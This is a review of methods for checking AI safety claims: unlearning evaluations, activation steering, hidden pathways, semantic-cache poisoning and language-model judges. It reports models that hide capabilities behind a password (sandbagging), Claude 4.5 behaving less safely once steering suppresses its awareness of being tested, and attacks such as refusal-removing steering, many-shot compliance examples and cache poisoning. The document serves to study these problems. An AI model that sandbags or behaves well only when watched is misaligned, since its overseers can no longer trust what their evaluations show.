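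In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5, a model that processes both text and images, on text alone to stop it answering harmful requests, then tested it with harmful images. The attack success rate fell from 86% to 1%, but the model's internal states for those images hardly changed, with a CKA of 0.95 between the original and unlearned models. In the other five combinations of model and training, unlearning transferred better between text and images when CKA was lower. Balaji and colleagues think the training changed how LLaVA selects its answer, near the output, without changing how it represents the images.

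The high CKA didn't reflect the change in the model's answers on the original test, but it was consistent with how much of the harmful behaviour remained. When the researchers wrote the harmful requests as text inside images, the unlearned model failed to refuse 69.2% of them, and an automatic safety classifier judged 16.3% of its answers unsafe. The true rate of unsafe answers probably lies between these figures, since human judges found that the 69.2% included some meaningless replies and that the classifier missed about half of the unsafe answers.

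Conversely, a language model's states can move without the model forgetting. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) trained a model to answer correctly only when the prompt contained a password, then used the circuit-breaker method to push its states for other prompts away from where they had been. With the password, its accuracy was still within 0.04 of the base model's, so the change in states for other prompts didn't show that the model had lost the knowledge. Le and colleagues also moved the altered states back to almost exactly where they would be in an unlocked model, but the correct answers didn't return.

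### What a claim of removal needs

A developer who has to delete someone's personal data claims that the model is now much as it would be if it had never trained on that data. A developer who removes hazardous knowledge claims that the model can no longer supply it. A model retrained without the data in question is the right reference for the first claim but not for the second, because it can still work out a good deal from the rest of its training data.

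Zhao and colleagues removed 3,000 images from a collection of ten kinds of object and retrained several vision transformer image classifiers on the rest. The models still classified 86% to 94% of the removed images correctly, because their earlier training on other images had taught them useful features. This result is fully consistent with a claim that the removed images no longer influence the models, but it would be a failure if the aim were to stop the models recognising those images.

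The same study shows why scores based on outputs need a baseline as well. Its main score multiplies three terms,

(1 − Δ_removed) × (1 − Δ_kept) × (1 − Δ_new),

where each Δ is the difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on one set of images. A perfect match scores 1. On the ten-object collection, an untouched vision transformer already scored 0.89, so a method that reaches 0.93 has achieved much less than the number suggests.

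Distance from the original model does not by itself show that a model has forgotten data, because the model may have moved in a direction that retraining without that data would never take. The developer needs several retrained models to measure how much they differ from each other, and must compare the unlearned model with that range at a layer where the original falls clearly outside it. As *Erased, but Not Gone* points out, a result outside the range shows that the model is inconsistent with retraining, but a result inside it means only that the test detected no difference, which doesn't guarantee privacy.

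The choice of measure can also affect the result. Under SVCCA, another common measure of similarity, the retrained models looked less alike than they did under CKA, and the unlearned models looked closer to the retrained ones. A developer who could choose the measure after seeing the results might be able to pick one that gives the conclusion they want.

A large distance between a model's old and new representations shows at most that the model has changed, which isn't enough to show that it has forgotten hazardous knowledge. The model may be broken, or its states may have been rearranged with the knowledge intact. If users can only send the model inputs, the developer needs to test it with varied prompts, repeated sampling and other kinds of input, such as text inside images. If outsiders can download the weights, the developer also needs relearning tests, because the prompts in Xu and colleagues'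 experiments didn't elicit the knowledge that relearning restored.

The result of such a test depends heavily on the data used for relearning. In the gradient-ascent run described above, relearning on a small amount of the forgotten text recovered most of the accuracy, but the same amount of retained text raised it only to 0.05%. Ten times as much retained text raised it to 75.9%. A developer who tried only the smaller amount of retained text would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Developers should therefore test relearning with several kinds and amounts of data and several learning rates, including low ones that don't damage the model. The relearning data should also leave out the forgotten facts used in the final test, so that the model can't score well just by learning the answers again.

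Finally, the developer has to compare the speed of relearning with that of a model that never had the knowledge. Retraining a large language model without that knowledge is usually impractical, but the developer can run a smaller test by teaching a model some invented facts, applying the unlearning method, and timing its relearning against a copy that never saw them. Chen and colleagues similarly used an untaught model to check embedding attacks. The smaller test evaluates the unlearning method, but it doesn't show whether the original knowledge was removed, because facts from a short round of training may be easier to erase than knowledge learned from thousands of documents.

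## Does a steered state still carry the meaning of its prompt?

Researchers who use activation steering as evidence usually assume that it changes only one thing about a model. Mishra and colleagues cite a case where much depends on this assumption. Anthropic reported that Claude 4.5 produced almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests. When researchers steered the model to suppress its awareness of being tested, unsafe behaviour increased, reaching 8% in one trial. If steering removed only that awareness, the 8% estimates what the model would do with the same prompts outside a test. If steering also changed something else, some of the 8% may be a side effect.

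### How large a steering shift is

Steering replaces a state h with h + λv, where v is the steering vector and λ its strength. Suppose two prompts that a model refuses produce the states (4, 1) and (6, 3) at some layer, and two that it answers produce (1, 2) and (3, 0). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 1), so the difference-of-means vector is v = (3, 1). Subtracting v from every state of a refused prompt (λ = −1) moves the average refused state to (2, 1), the average answered state. The total change soon differs from λv, because states at later token positions also depend on earlier states that have been shifted.

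By cosine similarity, such a shift can look like no change at all. Let h have length 100, and add a vector of length 5 at right angles to it. The new length is √(100² + 5²) ≈ 100.125, so the cosine similarity between the old and new states is

100 / 100.125 ≈ 0.9988,

an angle of 2.9 degrees. RILKE's threshold of 0.9 would treat the two states as the same question. But the average refused prompt and the average answered prompt may themselves be only 5 apart, if most of the length of 100 comes from a component that all prompts share. The shift would then cover the whole distance between refusing and answering.

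### Can a prompt produce the same state?

Mishra and colleagues proved that, almost surely, no prompt can put a model into the state that steering produces. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has finitely many prompts, so the states that prompts can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. A steering shift chosen without reference to those points has no real chance of moving the model exactly onto one.

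The proof adapts the one by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts produce different states. The new step is to show that the distance between a steered state and another prompt's ordinary state isn't always zero. The theorem comes in three versions:

- If v is random, this distance can't always be zero, because setting v to 0 gives the distance between two unsteered states.
- If v is a difference of means, it depends on the parameters, and nobody can simply set it to 0. Mishra and colleagues instead construct parameters for which the steered state misses the other one. This version requires at least two prompts in each contrasting set.
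- If someone chooses v to force a match at one token position, the states almost surely differ again at the next position.

All three rely on the original proof's assumptions. They don't cover models with rounded weights either, although the experiments gave similar results for a model with weights rounded to four bits.

The theorem doesn't depend on the size of the shift. Adding a vector of length 0.000001 also makes a state unreachable, though nobody would expect the output to change. So being unreachable in this exact sense doesn't show that a state is unnatural in any way that matters.

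Mishra and colleagues steered three chat models of about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters in two ways. They subtracted a refusal vector from the states of ten harmful requests, and added an "evil" persona vector to the states of ten ordinary questions. They then searched for a prompt that would produce the states. Their algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose state matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered every prompt from the unsteered states, but with steered states it failed at the first token every time because no token's state was close to the steered one.

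The researchers then made the algorithm accept the nearest token at each position, even when no token matched. This usually reconstructed the original prompt exactly, and otherwise came very close. But when given the reconstructed prompts, the model always behaved as if unsteered. For example, Llama-3.2-1B normally answered a question about getting ahead in a career by recommending clear goals and new skills. When steered with the persona vector, it recommended sabotage. The prompt reconstructed from the steered states was the same question, word for word, and the model answered it with the usual advice.

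The words of the prompt can thus still be recovered from the steered states, but the model no longer responds as it normally would to those words. By the output test, this is a soundness error, since the nearest text the search found predicts the wrong reply. However, the search was narrow because it considered only prompts of the same length, matched position by position, and the first position has only as many candidates as there are tokens.

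In a second experiment, the researchers put up to 64 examples of harmful questions with compliant answers before the request. With 32 or more, Llama often stopped refusing, as it does under steering. But its states were further from the steered states than they were with no examples, and the distance grew with the number of examples. So the two methods overcame refusal through different states. The distances don't show how different the mechanisms were, because 64 examples add a lot of other information to a state, all of which affects Euclidean distance. Other searches, including automatic prompt optimisation, also failed to reproduce the steered states.

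### A model that resists a prompt but not steering

Mishra and colleagues also compared steering with one fixed prompt-only attack on 572 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests for which each attack succeeded:

| Model | No attack | Prompt-only attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.038 | 0.928 | 0.990 |
| The same model after LAT | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.910 |

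The second row shows that success with steering doesn't imply success with this particular prompt, but it doesn't show that the trained model was safe from text attacks. Hu and colleagues found that fluent prompts from a diffusion model defeated a LAT-trained version of Llama-3-8B on 94% of requests. In that case, the steering result was a better guide to the risk from text attacks than the 0.000. The scoring was also crude, because it searched replies for certain phrases and could count a meaningless reply as a success.

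### Could a nearby prompt have the same effect?

Even if no text produces a steered state exactly, some text might produce a state close enough to have the same effect, because real states sit on activation plateaus, where small shifts barely change the output. Mishra and colleagues leave this question to future work, so the theorem does not yet rule out a prompt that makes the model behave as it does under steering.

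Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that text and steering can be interchangeable on a narrow measure. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say certain statements, such as ones typical of a narcissist. Before each question they gave up to 128 examples of answers in that character, and they steered the model towards or away from it. In simplified form, their formula for the log-odds that the model answers in character is

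log-odds = a + b·m + c·N^(1−α),

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and a is the model's starting inclination. The exponent makes each further example count for less. Suppose a is −4. Steering that adds 4 brings the chance of an in-character answer to 50%, and so do enough examples to add 4. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, averaged over five characters.

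The two studies don't conflict. Bigelow and colleagues compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which can be equal for very different internal states, while Mishra and colleagues compare the states themselves. Outputs usually matter more for a safety argument, but a match on one yes-or-no question doesn't show that whole replies would match.

### Why different vectors can have the same effect

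Later layers respond much more to some directions than to others, so two steering vectors can differ greatly and still do the same thing. For small shifts, the change in the logits is roughly λJv, where J records how fast each logit changes with each coordinate of the state. If Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv,

and adding v₀ to the steering vector makes no difference. Suppose the later layers ignore the second of two coordinates. Then (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same effect, although the cosine similarity between them is −0.8.

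Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) use this argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* to conclude that nobody can identify a unique steering vector from its effect on a model's behaviour. Strictly, the argument requires directions that have no effect on the later layers' output for any prompt, since J changes with the prompt. A trained model may have no such direction. But it does have many directions with very little effect, as Wang and colleagues' measurements of GPT-2 Small showed, and these are enough for the argument to hold in practice.

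Their experiments are less convincing than the argument. They made steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, in a Llama model and a Qwen model. To each vector they added random vectors of length 1 at right angles to it. Automatic classifiers scored the replies. The scores with and without the addition differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the usual 0.2 cut-off for a negligible effect. But if the original vector has length 5, adding a vector of length 1 turns it by only 11 degrees. Random directions also tend to have unusually little effect. Even so, when they tried 50 random directions for each trait, the average difference exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of trait and model.

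They also compared each difference-of-means vector with the direction in which the states varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two were about 123 degrees apart, yet the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The sign of the second direction is arbitrary, so the method could just as easily have returned the opposite vector, which should push sentiment the other way. Perhaps neither vector changed the scores much. A comparison with the unsteered model would show whether either did.

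However strong or weak the experiments are, the mathematical point limits what we can conclude from a successful steering vector. Its success shows that moving in that direction changes the trait, but not that the model uses that direction to represent the trait. The distance between two steering vectors is also poor evidence that they have different effects.

### Straight lines and curves

Some concepts form curves in a model's internal space, and steering in a straight line moves the state off the curve. Suppose the seven days of the week lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and we steer from Monday to Thursday. Halfway along the arc, the state is between Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.45 from each and 2 from Saturday. Halfway along the straight line, it is near the centre of the circle, 0.81 from Tuesday and Wednesday and 1.22 from Saturday. If the model's prediction of the day depended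 on these distances, it would be much less certain at the midpoint of the straight line.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers gave the model simple questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", averaged the states for all questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for the model's output probabilities. Weekdays and months formed loops, and letters and ages formed open curves. They then moved the state from one average to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

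Steering along the curve moved the model's answer through the values in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Steering along the straight line made the answer jump between values that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated tokens more likely than any day or month. The next table shows the outputs' distance from the curve of natural outputs, summed over each path. The last two columns show how well distances between states correlate with distances between outputs, with the distances between states measured along the curve in one column and along the straight line in the other.

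| Task | Straying, straight line | Straying, curve | Correlation, straight line | Correlation, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

The method partly explains the correlations that make distance along the curve look like an almost perfect proxy for differences in output. Two open curves that pass through the same letters in the same order will nearly always give highly correlated distances, because both distances grow with every letter in between. The steering results are better evidence, and so is a reverse test in which Wurgaft and colleagues searched for states that would make the outputs change in a natural order. In all four tasks, the paths they found were closer to the fitted curve than a straight line was.

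Straight-line steering can also change properties it was meant to preserve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Llama-3.2-1B read long lists of random numbers and learned to predict their distribution. The researchers steered from the average state for lists with a mean of 300 towards the average state for lists with a mean of 700. Both sets of lists had a standard deviation of 100, but when the predicted mean reached 500, the predicted spread was much too large. Following a fitted curve kept the spread much closer to 100. Wurgaft and colleagues found something similar with words arranged on a 5 × 5 grid, which the model learned from examples. Moving along the fitted surface changed the row and left the column almost unchanged, while moving in a straight line made the model jump between positions.

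None of this makes ordinary steering vectors safe to interpret. Fitting a curve requires many values in a known order, and there is no obvious list of values between refusing and complying. The comparison also covers only the points between the endpoints, because the curve and the straight line start and end at the same averages. Finally, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the original state with a point on the path instead of adding a vector to it, which removed whatever else the state held about the prompt at that layer and position.

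Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, proposed a formula for what happens when steering gets stronger. They assume that natural states lie near a low-dimensional surface, and that the rest of the model handles a state less reliably the further it is from that surface. At steering strength m, the validity of the state is

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p),

where m₀ is the strength at which the steered state meets the surface, and L and p determine how fast validity falls. The log-odds of the intended trait are (αm + β)·D(m) + b. The log-odds of a usable answer depend on D(m) alone. If m₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 1, α = 1 and β = 0, the formula gives:

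| Strength m | Validity D(m) | Gain in the trait, m·D(m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Past a strength of 2, steering harder weakens the trait as well as the quality of the answer. Xu and colleagues fitted such curves to two models and three sets of tasks, including tests of power-seeking, and in most cases the formula explained more than 95% of the variation. However, they inferred the distance to the surface from the same results that the formula was meant to explain, instead of measuring it. The formula also has separate values of m₀, L and p for positive and negative strengths, which gives it up to nine adjustable numbers for each trait curve, so it would probably fit whatever the reason strong steering makes answers worse. It describes the trade-off well, but is weak evidence that distance from natural states causes it.

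### Harmless and pernicious departures

Leaving the region of natural states need not matter. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call a departure harmless if the later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it produces the expected result through a mechanism the model never normally uses. They give a small network as an example. It has three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is high enough, and it assigns an input to class A if the outputs add up to more than zero. Otherwise the input belongs to class B. There are two natural states in each class:

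| State | Coordinates | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The steering vector, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), is the average of the A states minus the average of the B states. Adding it moves both B states into class A, so the steering works perfectly if judged only by the resulting class. But the first steered state reaches class A through unit 3, which no natural state activates, while the second uses unit 1, as a natural A state does. Both are 0.87 from the nearest natural state, so distance can't distinguish them.

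A departure can also affect the output only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and a number supplied by the context. For natural states, the network chooses C only if this number exceeds 1.25. After steering has activated unit 3, the number only has to exceed 0.75. A researcher who tested the steered network only with numbers below 0.75 would miss this effect.

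Whether a departure is harmful depends on what the developer claims. If a developer claims only that adding the vector produces class A, it doesn't matter which unit is responsible. But the result for the first B state is misleading if the developer claims to have found how the network normally recognises class A. Grant and colleagues offer no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

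### An attempt to tell them apart

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), Liu and Chen tested possible methods on language models in which they knew the answer. They planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, but an unusual internal state could activate them. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she". Liu and Chen changed internal states to switch the model's choice, then turned the pathways off to see which successes had depended on them.

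They scored each method by how well it separated successes that used a planted pathway from genuine ones. Perfect separation scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means that the method tends to rank them the wrong way round. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks:

| Method | Pathway drives single units outside their normal range | Only the combination of units is abnormal |
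|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Keep later units within their normal range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Also move later activity towards natural patterns | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance was often worse than guessing at identifying the genuine successes, which means that successes with the wrong mechanism tended to lie closer to natural states. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways allowed small, ordinary-looking shifts to change the decision, while genuine successes often needed larger ones. Filtering by closeness to natural states would have kept many of the wrong cases and discarded genuine ones.

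The other two methods look at what happens after the shift. They rerun the model with the activity of later units held to levels that occur in natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the decision disappears. This worked well when the pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range, but was unreliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

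In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of the successes of standard methods depended heavily on units outside their normal range, and at most 0.2% did for shifts along a difference of means. This is evidence against hidden pathways that rely on such units, but not against those in which only the combination of units is abnormal, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of planted cases of that kind. Directions found by an optimiser need more caution than differences of means. When Liu and Chen trained a search for the best direction on a model with detectable planted pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task relied mainly on those pathways. Because the pathways were planted, these figures don't show how common they are in ordinary models.

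### Checking an intervention against natural variation

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B arrives at a statement of confidence in its own answer, and checked directly whether their changes to its internal state had pushed the model into unnatural states. Steering the state at the line break just after the answer raised or lowered the stated confidence, while steering at the next token had no effect. Replacing the state at the line break with an average, or with the state from another question, also had an effect.

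They report that the shifts from all their interventions stayed within the variation between pairs of natural states, and that the shifts were about as large at the following token. The first comparison is lenient, because a shift of ordinary length can still move a state far from any natural one. On the circle of weekdays, for example, neighbouring days are 0.87 apart and the most distant ones 1.95. The centre is 1 from every day, so moving a state there is well within the natural variation between pairs, although no natural state lies near it.

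The second comparison is more useful because it rules out the possibility that any shift of that size, at any position, changes the stated confidence. But the effect could still arise because later layers read from the line break, so that an unnatural state there would do more damage than one at the next token.

Exchanging states between questions resolves much of this doubt. The state that Kumaran and colleagues inserted came from a real prompt, so it was reachable, even if its combination with the rest of the new prompt wasn't. Inserting a state from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, and the reverse exchange raised it. Exchanges between two answers with similar confidence had much less effect. Damage from an unnatural combination should have appeared in both kinds of exchange, so the difference is good evidence that the state carries information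 about confidence.

### Using steering as evidence about prompts

As with embedding-space attacks, a successful steering attack is a direct threat only if outsiders have the model's weights. If they can only send prompts, the attack's success gives testers a reason to look for text with the same effect. A failed steering attack doesn't show that the model is safe, because Mishra and colleagues found that a long series of examples could overcome refusal through states far from the steered ones.

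The 8% figure for Claude 4.5 is meant to estimate a rate under ordinary use, so it needs further support. Steering may have removed the model's awareness of being tested, but it might also have disturbed the model in a general way that made it less careful. The estimate would be more credible if unrelated vectors that disturbed the model as much left the rate near zero, and if prompts that looked more like real use raised it by a similar amount without steering. If the model misbehaved only when steered, the 8% could still be right, because the more realistic prompts might not have convinced it that it wasn't being tested.

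## How can the proxy be tested before an argument rests on it?

Semantic caches show what such a test looks like. A semantic cache saves money by storing a language model's past answers. When a new question arrives, the cache compares its embedding, which comes from a separate encoder, with those of earlier questions, and returns a stored answer if the cosine similarity passes a threshold. The cache therefore relies on soundness by the response test, and anyone who checks the answers can count the errors. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, did this for about 210,000 requests from two public benchmarks. With a loose threshold, 11% to 34% of requests got a wrong answer. For example, "How do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription" have very similar embeddings but need different answers. (The true rates are probably somewhat lower, because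 a check by people found errors in the benchmarks' own labels.)

### A procedure in six steps

Anyone who wants to use distance in a safety argument can make a similar count first:

1. State which test of sameness the argument needs. Pairs labelled by the response test can't support a claim about entailment.
2. Collect pairs that keep the meaning despite a large change of wording, such as translations, and pairs that change the meaning with a small one, such as an added "not". Without both kinds, a measure that only counts shared words could do well.
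3. Measure the distances in the model, at the layer and token position, and with the measure that the argument will use.
4. Measure the distances between unrelated texts as well. A similarity of 0.98 means little if unrelated inputs also reach it, as they did in SkiLa.
5. Choose a threshold on one set of pairs and report its errors on another. Give the share of faithful pairs it rejects and the share of changed pairs it accepts.
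6. Repeat the test with pairs that someone has built to defeat the measure.

The fifth step may show that no threshold is good enough. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a changed text is at least as close to the original as a faithful one, every threshold that accepts the faithful text also accepts the changed one. Such overlaps are common in caches. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) cites results in which the similarities of correct and incorrect matches overlapped heavily and the best threshold varied widely between embeddings.

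The same procedure works for evaluations of unlearning, which compare two models instead of two texts. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed that a distance between models should respond to changes that affect what a model can do and ignore changes that don't. As a baseline, they used the distance between two training runs of BERT that differed only in their random starting point. They then deleted directions from the last layer's states, starting with those of least variance, and had to delete 97% of them before the distance measured by CKA exceeded the baseline. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicted sentiment from the states had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Another common measure, PWCCA, was too sensitive to the random starting point. It placed the seventh layers of two training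 runs further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same run.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests a threshold on 1,000 rewrites, of which 200 change the meaning:

| Rewrites | Number | Share accepted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 800 | 95% | 760 |
| Changed | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 82% | 820 |

Of the 820 accepted rewrites, 60 (7.3%) changed the meaning. The developer could also report that the threshold wrongly accepted 6% of all rewrites, which is how Xin and Abouelseoud define their error rate, or that it missed 30% of the changed rewrites. All three figures are correct, but the first two depend on the share of changed rewrites in the set. If half of the 1,000 had changed the meaning, the threshold would have accepted 475 faithful rewrites and 150 changed ones, so 24% of the accepted rewrites would be wrong. The 30% would stay the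 same if the changes were of the same kind. With only 200 changed pairs, however, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 36%.

### Average and worst case

Suppose someone wants to get a changed text past the threshold and can try 20 versions. If the errors are independent, the threshold rejects all 20 with probability 0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008, so at least one passes with probability 0.9992.

The errors may well not be independent. If the measure always misses some kinds of change and always catches the others, trying 20 versions of the same change helps an attacker no more than trying one, and the probability stays at 0.3. But the attacker can also vary the kind of change and learn from each rejection.

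A better threshold doesn't solve the problem. If it missed only 1% of changes, the chance of getting at least one past it would still be 18% in 20 independent tries and more than 99% in 500. Even if it caught all 200 changed pairs, its miss rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (at 95% confidence), and at that rate the chance that at least one of 200 tries would succeed is 95%.

An average error rate cannot establish a worst-case claim, because the average describes only texts from the same source as the test set, while the claim covers every text, including those an attacker finds by searching for the measure's mistakes. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) makes this criticism of standard robustness tests and compares them with early privacy studies, which understated the risk by reporting the average success of attacks that detect whether a record was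 in the training data. Later studies targeted unusual records instead.

If the concern is the number of users rather than an attacker, a developer can estimate the worst case, not just the average, without testing every text. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each test query produces an unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates how the largest probabilities grow with the number of queries. It uses 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 100,000 queries in deployment. The same approach could estimate how close the closest changed pair would be in a much larger collection, assuming that the new pairs come from the same source as the old ones.

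Pairs that a measure scores wrongly can be quite easy to build. In the cache attacks that Zhang and colleagues studied, the attacker rewords a common question and adds text that makes the model give a harmful or false answer. The cache stores that answer and returns it to later users who ask the ordinary question, because the added text barely changes the embedding. Their defence deletes parts of the stored question and checks whether the rest becomes more similar to the new one. If it does, and the deleted part seems to have influenced the stored answer, the cache rejects the match. The defence blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of the planted entries while flagging 5% of legitimate ones.

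They argue that an embedding can lose the information that separates a valid match from an invalid one, and then no better way of comparing embeddings would recover it. This worry applies less to the hidden states of generative models, which almost surely differ for different prompts. The information is therefore still there, though the difference may be too small for any practical measure to detect.

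### Human readers and entailment

The procedure needs labels for which pairs keep their meaning, and even labels from people, the obvious source, can be wrong. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite claims from scientific papers, then asked four researchers whether each rewrite kept the meaning. The researchers said yes in 81.8% of 391 judgements. When two of them judged the same claim, they agreed 78.9% of the time. Most of that agreement could have arisen by chance, since most of the answers were "yes". Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, was only 0.25 out of 1, while a measure less sensitive to this imbalance gave 0.71.

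A bigger concern is that one researcher flagged 4.7% of rewrites as changed and another flagged 32.7%. At those rates, the developer in the example would have counted either 47 changed rewrites or 327. The guidelines had a sensible test for doubtful cases, which was whether any possible evidence would support one version but not the other. By this test, adding "approximately" to "20% better" changes the meaning. But the guidelines also listed "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" as equivalent, even though a single lost comparison could count against "consistently" and not "arguably".

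People agree more when the question is narrower. In *Brittlebench* (2026), annotators judged whether an edit to an exam question removed or changed something needed to reach the original answer, a question close to the response test. They agreed with each other 89% of the time, and a language-model judge agreed with them 94% of the time.

A less laborious option is to have a model check whether each text entails the other. *Anchor and Check* (2026) used a small model this way to group answers to trivia questions, and in an audit of 200 merged pairs, 8% were clearly wrong. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared several automatic groupings with a person's. Grouping by entailment did better than grouping by embedding distance on some scores and worse on others, so checking entailment isn't reliably more accurate in practice, even though it is closer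 to the definition of sameness. It is also the wrong check when an argument requires only that both texts get the same response.

### Language-model judges

A language model can also judge whether two texts mean the same thing. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B this way to validate a library of 68 small edits that are supposed to preserve meaning, such as typos, spacing changes and paraphrases. The model compared 313 pairs of texts. On average, it judged the meaning to be preserved 67% of the time for edits meant to preserve it, and 15% of the time for edits meant to change the content. For formatting changes, the rate was 100%.

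Embedding similarity had a moderate rank correlation with the judge's scores, 0.57. For edit distance, which counts changed characters, the correlation was −0.37. Tran regarded embedding similarity as too close to the judge to be a useful second check and used edit distance instead. The 0.57 correlation mildly supports the distance proxy, but it provides almost no evidence about small changes in wording that alter meaning, because most of the edits were designed to be harmless and many of those meant to change the content inserted hidden instructions rather than a word like "not" or "always". All the pairs also came from only six original texts.

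The judge could also have missed such changes. In one published example, it accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". The example is cut off there, but a "why" question is unlikely to have "Paris" as its answer.

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that embedding distance was strongly associated with independent ratings of how similar stretches of discussion were in meaning. This is good support for using distance to track how far discussions drift apart. But even a measure that ranks pairs well from "very different" to "highly similar" can miss a change in meaning caused by one altered word.

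In November 2026, Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested judges on exactly such changes. Kaliutau took 80 passages and changed one expression of certainty, frequency or precision in each. For example, a mineral that held "roughly 1.5 percent water" now held "exactly 1.5 percent". Four language models then judged whether the altered passage kept the original meaning, under three conditions:

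- Only the planted change separated the passage from the original.
- Another model had also reworded the rest of the passage, but kept the altered sentence word for word.
- The judge saw the same reworded passage, with an added instruction to check qualifications, negation, frequency and similar points.

Every approval in the table is an error:

| Judge | Change alone | Rest reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
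|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Among passages with a valid verdict in both conditions, rewording the text around the planted change raised false approvals by 23.3 to 60.0 percentage points. No judge approved a planted change when it was the only edit but rejected it when the rest of the passage was reworded. The rewording sometimes altered other claims too, and a review of 24 reworded passages found possible further changes in 20. Most of these should have given the judges more reason to reject a passage, so they are unlikely to explain the extra approvals. In one case, however, a new sentence softened the planted "always".

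Some judges noticed the change and approved it anyway. DeepSeek rejected a passage in which "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" had become "We always mistake familiarity for understanding", but it approved the reworded version, calling the difference a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist, it rejected the same text. The basic instruction had asked only whether the meaning was preserved, so the judge had to decide how much a changed word mattered. The procedure therefore begins by stating the test of sameness.

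The checklist may also make judges reject faithful texts. With the checklist, GLM rejected 8 of 77 originals that had been given a new heading. These were the only kind of faithful text in the study, so Kaliutau didn't test faithful paraphrases of whole passages.

The audit measured only judges, but its results also affect how distances should be tested. A developer who tests judges by planting small changes in otherwise identical text will underestimate how often they err on full rewrites. The test pairs should therefore include small changes of meaning inside heavily reworded passages. Distance probably has the same weakness, since the encoders in *Sentence Smith* made more errors when the true paraphrases used different words.

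A judge is less reliable on outputs found by searching for its mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges of harmfulness, which agree well with people on ordinary outputs, did little better than chance on the outputs of attacks. Some of these attacks collect false positives by trying many candidates.

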